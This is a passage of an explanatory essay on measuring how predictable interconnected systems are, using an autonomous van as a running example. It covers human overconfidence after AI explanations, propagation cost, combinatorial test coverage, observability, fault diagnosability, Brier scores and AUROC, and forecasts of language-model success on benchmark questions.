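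In experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Only some participants could see the model's formula. Those who saw a simple formula with two factors were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, because studying the formula may have distracted participants from the apartment itself. Such a model would pass a test of simulatability, which measures how well people can predict a model's output, while making its users worse at catching errors.

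Explanations can persuade people without informing them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. The tasks in the experiments included judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test.

One way to detect overconfidence is to ask people how sure they are of each prediction and compare their confidence with their accuracy:

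overconfidence = average confidence − share of predictions that are correct

Suppose the van's staff predict 60% of its stops correctly and are 65% sure on average, which makes them overconfident by 5 percentage points. After seeing explanations, they predict 65% correctly and are 85% sure. Prediction accuracy, the usual measure, has improved by 5 points, but their overconfidence has risen to 20 points.

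Another way is to include deliberate errors in a test and count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Suppose the staff watch recordings of 100 stops in which the van reports that the obstacle is only plastic and asks for permission to drive on. In 80 of them the report is right, but in the other 20 the obstacle is a person.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
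| Correct reports accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong reports accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 80 |

The staff make more correct decisions with the explanations, so the explanations would score well on a measure of overall accuracy. But the staff also accept 80% of the wrong reports instead of 50%, and each wrong report they accept could send the van towards a person. The overall benefit depends on how often the van is wrong. If half its reports were wrong, as they might be on a foggy night, the staff would make about 63 correct decisions in 100 without the explanations and about 58 with them.

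## Measuring interconnection and predictability

How often the van is wrong partly determines whether explanations help its staff more than they mislead them, so somebody has to forecast its error rate. Engineers have several measures that bear on how hard this forecast will be. Most describe something that ought to affect forecasting, such as the links between components or the conditions that testers have tried, and few measure how accurate the forecasts are.

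### How far a change can travel

A design structure matrix is a square table with the same components along its rows and its columns. A mark in a cell means that one component directly affects another. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used such tables to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Their measure, propagation cost, is the share of cells with a mark after someone has added all the indirect effects too:

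propagation cost = (pairs in which a change in one component can reach the other) / n²

Here n is the number of components. Each pair counts once in each direction, and each component counts as reaching itself. Four of the van's components form a chain in which the detector sends data to the tracker, the tracker sends data to the planner, and the planner sends commands to the motor controller.

| A change in the | reaches the detector | reaches the tracker | reaches the planner | reaches the controller |
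|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Itself | Directly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Tracker | No | Itself | Directly | Indirectly |
| Planner | No | No | Itself | Directly |
| Controller | No | No | No | Itself |

A change reaches its target in 10 of the 16 cells, so the propagation cost is 62.5%. If the four components had no links, only the diagonal would count, and it would be 25%. Hard braking also tilts the camera, which links the controller back to the detector. With that link, a change to any component can reach all four, and the propagation cost rises to 100%.

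One link can therefore matter much more than its share of the total. Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, gives an example with 12 components in a hierarchy of modules. Engineers accidentally add two links, which raises the share of cells with a direct mark only from 33% to 34%. But one of the new links closes a long loop, which raises the propagation cost from 56% to 100%. Sturtevant also generated 10,000 random networks with as many components and links as the original hierarchy. Their propagation cost averaged 94% and was never below 51%, so the hierarchy's 56% was close to the minimum.

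Propagation cost depends only on whether a path exists, not on how strong or fast the links are. Braking tilts the camera only slightly and briefly, but that link counts as much as the one from the tracker to the planner, which relies on every report the tracker sends. A loop that corrects errors also counts the same as one that amplifies them. The motor controller and the wheel-speed sensor form a loop, so as a pair they score 100%, even though this loop makes the van's speed easy to forecast.

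The table is also only as accurate as the list of links it is built from. In software, engineers usually find the links with a program that reads the source code and records which files use which others. This program would find the link from the tracker to the planner but not the one from the brakes to the camera, which runs through the van's suspension. It might also miss links like the shared list of addresses behind the 2025 AWS outage.

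### Whether the scores predict defects

The best evidence that these links matter comes from one large software company. Sturtevant followed the company's files through eight releases, which gave 94,364 observations. He classed a file as "core" if many files depended on it, directly or indirectly, and it depended on many others, and as "peripheral" if it had few dependencies in either direction.

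Core files had 3.4 times as many bug fixes as peripheral ones after he allowed for each file's size, age, internal complexity and recent feature work. Among files with simple code, that meant about 20 fixes per 100 core files in each release, compared with six per 100 peripheral files. Some of the difference may be because programmers notice more bugs in core files, which so much other code uses. The result concerns the position of individual files, so it does not show that a system with a higher overall score has more defects.

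Comparisons of whole systems give less clear results. Hansen, Jonasson and Neukirchen (2011) examined 1,141 open-source Java projects and found that the number of open defects depended significantly on all three of their measures of architecture, one of which concerned excess coupling. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) summarises a smaller study in which Premraj and Herzig used data from some Java projects to predict defects in others. Twenty-five measures of how the code was linked predicted defects no better than nine ordinary measures of the code itself, and combining the two sets gave worse predictions.

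*Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) compared propagation cost with the maintenance records of 41 projects. In projects with higher propagation cost, different changes and different programmers tended to involve the same files more often, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This overlap makes software harder to maintain, but it does not measure the number of defects.

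They also found that the score is hard to compare between systems of different sizes. Among open-source projects with more than 1,000 files, 70% scored below 20%, compared with about 48% of smaller projects. Very small systems score higher partly because of how the score is calculated, since four unlinked components score 25% and 100 score 1%.

Mo and colleagues prefer their own measure, the decoupling level, which is high when a system consists of many small modules that programmers can change independently. Its correlations with the same records were somewhat stronger, between 0.61 and 0.77 in absolute value. In one commercial product, it changed by 10 points or more at three moments when, they write, propagation cost did not change. But propagation cost fell from 10% to 6% at one of those moments, a large drop for a score that was already low.

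Even a score that predicted defects perfectly would only partly measure predictability. A manager who knows that core files will need more repairs can plan her programmers' time, but she doesn't know what the software will do when a bug takes effect.

### How many combinations the tests have tried

Engineers can also measure how much of a system's possible behaviour they have already seen. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all two-way, three-way or larger combinations of values that a set of tests has included at least once. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of these combinations, even if nobody designed the tests to do so. Engineers can therefore calculate the coverage of tests they have already run.

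Suppose the van's testers care about rain, darkness, loose plastic and a weak radio signal, each of which is either present or absent. They run one test with none of these conditions, one with rain and darkness, one with plastic and a weak signal, and one with all four. The six pairs of conditions have four combinations each, or 24 in total, and the tests include 20 of them, so two-way coverage is 83%. Three-way coverage is only 50%, because the tests include 16 of the 32 possible three-way combinations.

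The testers never tried plastic with a strong signal, or a weak signal without plastic, so if the van stood still for four minutes in a test, they could not tell whether the plastic or the weak signal was responsible. Two more tests, one with rain and plastic and the other with darkness and a weak signal, would raise two-way coverage to 100% and three-way coverage to 75%.

Real test sets vary widely in how many combinations of variable values they cover. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests of a NASA spacecraft missed only about 6% of two-way combinations. NIST's page about the method uses a stricter count, by which the tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. An open-source test set for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, covered less than half of the two-way combinations and almost none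 of the three-way ones.

These shares are a rough guide to the remaining risk only because most of the failures NIST studied needed very few conditions. Full two-way coverage can still miss the rarer failures that need more conditions. Kuhn and colleagues write that two-way tests would be unlikely to find the medical-device fault that needed four conditions at once.

The calculation also leaves out any condition the testers didn't list. It counts a combination as covered after a single test, although a van that passes one sheet of plastic safely may stop for the next.

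### Working out hidden states from outputs

Knowing a system's current state usually helps to predict what it will do next, but much of that state may be hidden. In the 1960s, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea of observability. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works can determine its hidden state from its outputs over time.

An object moves along a straight track at constant speed, with a position p in metres and a speed v in metres per second. After each second, p becomes p + v. A position sensor reveals both quantities, because the difference between readings one second apart is the speed. A speed sensor can show that the object moved 30 metres in ten seconds, but it can't reveal the position because it doesn't show where the object started.

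The rank test gives the same answer for any linear system, meaning one whose next state is a weighted sum of its current state variables. Engineers write such a system with two tables of numbers, A and C:

next state = A × current state

output = C × current state

They then stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of state variables. Each product shows how a later output depends on the starting state. The system is observable if and only if this stack has rank n, meaning it has n linearly independent rows. For the moving object, n is 2 and A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

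| Sensor | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| Speed, with a tether on the object | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 2 | Yes |

The last row shows the effect of adding a link. Suppose an elastic tether connects the object to a post at position zero, and each second it reduces the object's speed by 0.1 metres per second for every metre between them. Position now affects speed, so the speed sensor's readings also give information about position. If the sensor reads 3 metres per second and then 2 one second later, the object must have been 10 metres past the post at the first reading. The added link makes the hidden state and the object's next movements easier to work out.

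Links can also hide information. Without its motor controller, the van would slow down on hills and when it was full, so an onlooker could guess something about its load from its speed. The better the controller keeps the speed steady, the easier the speed is to forecast and the harder it is to infer the load from it.

A system can pass the rank test and still produce poor estimates. If each position reading can be off by 5 metres, a speed calculated from two readings taken one second apart can be off by 10 metres per second. Engineers can grade observability with the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each part of the state affects the outputs. Even when the present state is known, the future can be hard to forecast, because small errors grow if the system's Lyapunov exponent is positive.

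Observability also differs from explainability, since the detector's engineers can observe its entire state but still cannot explain its mistake.

### Faults that an observer can diagnose or foretell

The rank test suits systems whose quantities vary smoothly. Other systems jump from one state to another when an event occurs, such as a radio failing or a command arriving. Engineers call these discrete-event systems and assume that an observer sees only some of the events.

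A fault is diagnosable if the observer can always work out, within a limited number of later events, that it has happened. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes diagnosability as one of several properties that concern what an observer can learn from partial information. Genc and Lafortune call a fault predictable if the observer can always become certain, before it happens, that it will.

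The van's radio could meet either condition, both or neither:

- If a broken radio is silent and a working one is silent whenever it has nothing to report, staff may never learn that it has failed. The fault is neither diagnosable nor predictable.
- If a working radio sends a signal every second, and only a failure stops the signal, staff will know within seconds. The fault is diagnosable but not predictable.
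- If the radio always gives a low-battery warning before it fails, and always fails after the warning, staff can foretell the fault. They can also diagnose it, because once they know that it must happen, they need only wait long enough.

The second design is the first with an added link, which lets staff diagnose the failure. If windy weather could also silence the signal indefinitely, they could no longer do so, because they could not tell a broken radio from a weak signal.

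The Uber, AWS and Waymo failures loosely resemble faults that are diagnosable but not predictable. However, diagnosing a fault in this sense means recognising that a known type of fault has occurred, whereas the investigators had to discover what type of fault they were looking for.

The formal definition of predictability is also stricter than the ordinary one about false alarms. A warning that precedes every failure but is a false alarm one time in 20 does not count, although most people would find it useful. The definition is less strict about timing, since a warning that comes only a moment before the failure does count. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (2013) adds time to the model so that engineers can require a minimum period of notice.

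In this field, "opacity" is usually something designers want. A system is opaque if an outsider who watches it can never be certain of a secret. A van carrying medicines might be opaque if it sent the same messages and took the same routes as vans carrying books. The framework paper lists several versions of opacity, which differ in whether the secret is the system's starting state, its current state or a state it was in some number of steps ago. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) is an overview of the subject. Neural networks are called opaque in a different sense, because they are hard to understand.

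Researchers have methods for checking diagnosability whose running time grows moderately with the number of states. But each added component multiplies the number of states, so the counting argument applies to the work of proving that a fault is predictable, rather than to whether the fault is predictable.

### Scoring forecasts

The most direct way to measure predictability is to make forecasts and check how accurate they are. Forecasters first specify the exact event and period, for example that an autonomous van will stand still for more than a minute on its next trip. They record a probability before each trip and compare it with what happened. The trips must be new, because a formula fitted to old trips may predict those well and others badly.

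A common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for trip i, and oᵢ is 1 if the van made a long stop and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

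Suppose the van makes a long stop on 10% of its trips. A forecaster who always answers 10% scores 0.09 on average. A fifth of trips take place on windy days, when the chance of a long stop is 40%, and on other days the chance is 2.5%. A forecaster who checks the wind and gives those figures scores 0.0675 on average, a quarter lower.

Both forecasters are well calibrated, which means that when they give an event a probability of 10% or 40%, it happens about that often. But only the second can tell risky trips from safe ones. Researchers measure this ability by pairing trips that had a long stop with trips that did not, and calculating the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the trip with the stop a higher probability, counting ties as half. This share, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for the forecaster who always says 10% and about 0.83 for the one who checks the wind.

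Even with a value as high as 0.83, on a windy day she knows only that the van has a 40% chance of making a long stop, not whether it will.

A score depends on both the forecaster and the system. If someone forecasts the van's stops well, the stops were predictable, but a bad forecast could mean either that they were unpredictable or that the forecaster missed relevant information, such as the wind.

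### Forecasting whether a model will succeed

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models. A model's average benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly, because using the average means assuming the same chance of success on easy and hard questions. They therefore rated each question on 18 scales, known as ADeLe. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and two other sources of difficulty (how unusual the question is and how long it takes).

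Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not need the ability at all, to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks by following written guidelines, and its ratings agreed well with people's. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

In their simplest illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. This comparison predicts the failure and roughly explains it, though it describes what the question requires, not what happens inside the model. Wood similarly predicts what his dog will do from what the dog wants.

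For each model, the researchers trained a separate program to forecast whether that model would answer correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The programs' average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from tasks included in their training, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. Calibration stayed good, with average gaps between forecast and actual success rates of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

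Zhou and colleagues compared this program with a language model they had trained to forecast success directly from the text of each question. The two performed equally well on familiar tasks, but the language model's score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The language model took 300 hours to train on a powerful processor, whereas the program that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. In this case, forecasts based on ratings that people could understand were more accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

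The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. It is unclear how this figure relates to the 2025 version, where GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones.

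AUROC and accuracy are different measures, and accuracy can mislead without a baseline. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so anyone who always predicted success would have been right 84% of the time without knowing anything about the questions.

Forecasts for the strongest models may also need harder questions than these. The researchers had few questions that o1 and similar models usually failed. Forecasts for models that reason at length before answering also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. Today's leading models are far more capable than o1, so they would fail even fewer of these questions.

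### Changing the links and scoring again

Zhou and colleagues scored forecasts for models that answered questions alone, and Sturtevant counted repairs in files with different links. Neither study directly tested whether interconnection makes behaviour harder to predict. To do so, an experimenter would keep the components and tasks the same, change only the links, give forecasters equal information and practice with each version, and then score their forecasts on new cases.

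Kim and colleagues came close to measuring how interconnection affects predictability when they fitted a model to forecast the success rates of AI teams. But the model forecast only averages, so it could not show whether links between agents make it harder to forecast how a team will handle a particular task.

Such an experiment would have to allow for changes in how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the van originally drove on by itself once the road looked clear, and made a long stop on only 1% of trips. A forecaster who always answered 1% would have scored about 0.01. Then the company requires remote staff to confirm that the road is clear, and long stops rise to 10% of trips. The forecaster who checks the wind now scores 0.0675, nearly seven times worse, although she knows more about the van than the first forecaster did.

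Long stops have become harder to forecast because the outcome is in doubt more often. But the experimenter should also report how much each forecaster improves on always predicting the average rate. Otherwise, a poor score could look like a lack of understanding when it comes mostly from the higher rate of stops.

The choice of behaviour to predict could even reverse the result. The company added the confirmation rule so that the van would not drive into somebody it had failed to recognise. Forecasters predicting whether the van would move off with a person in front of it might well be more accurate with the link than without it.
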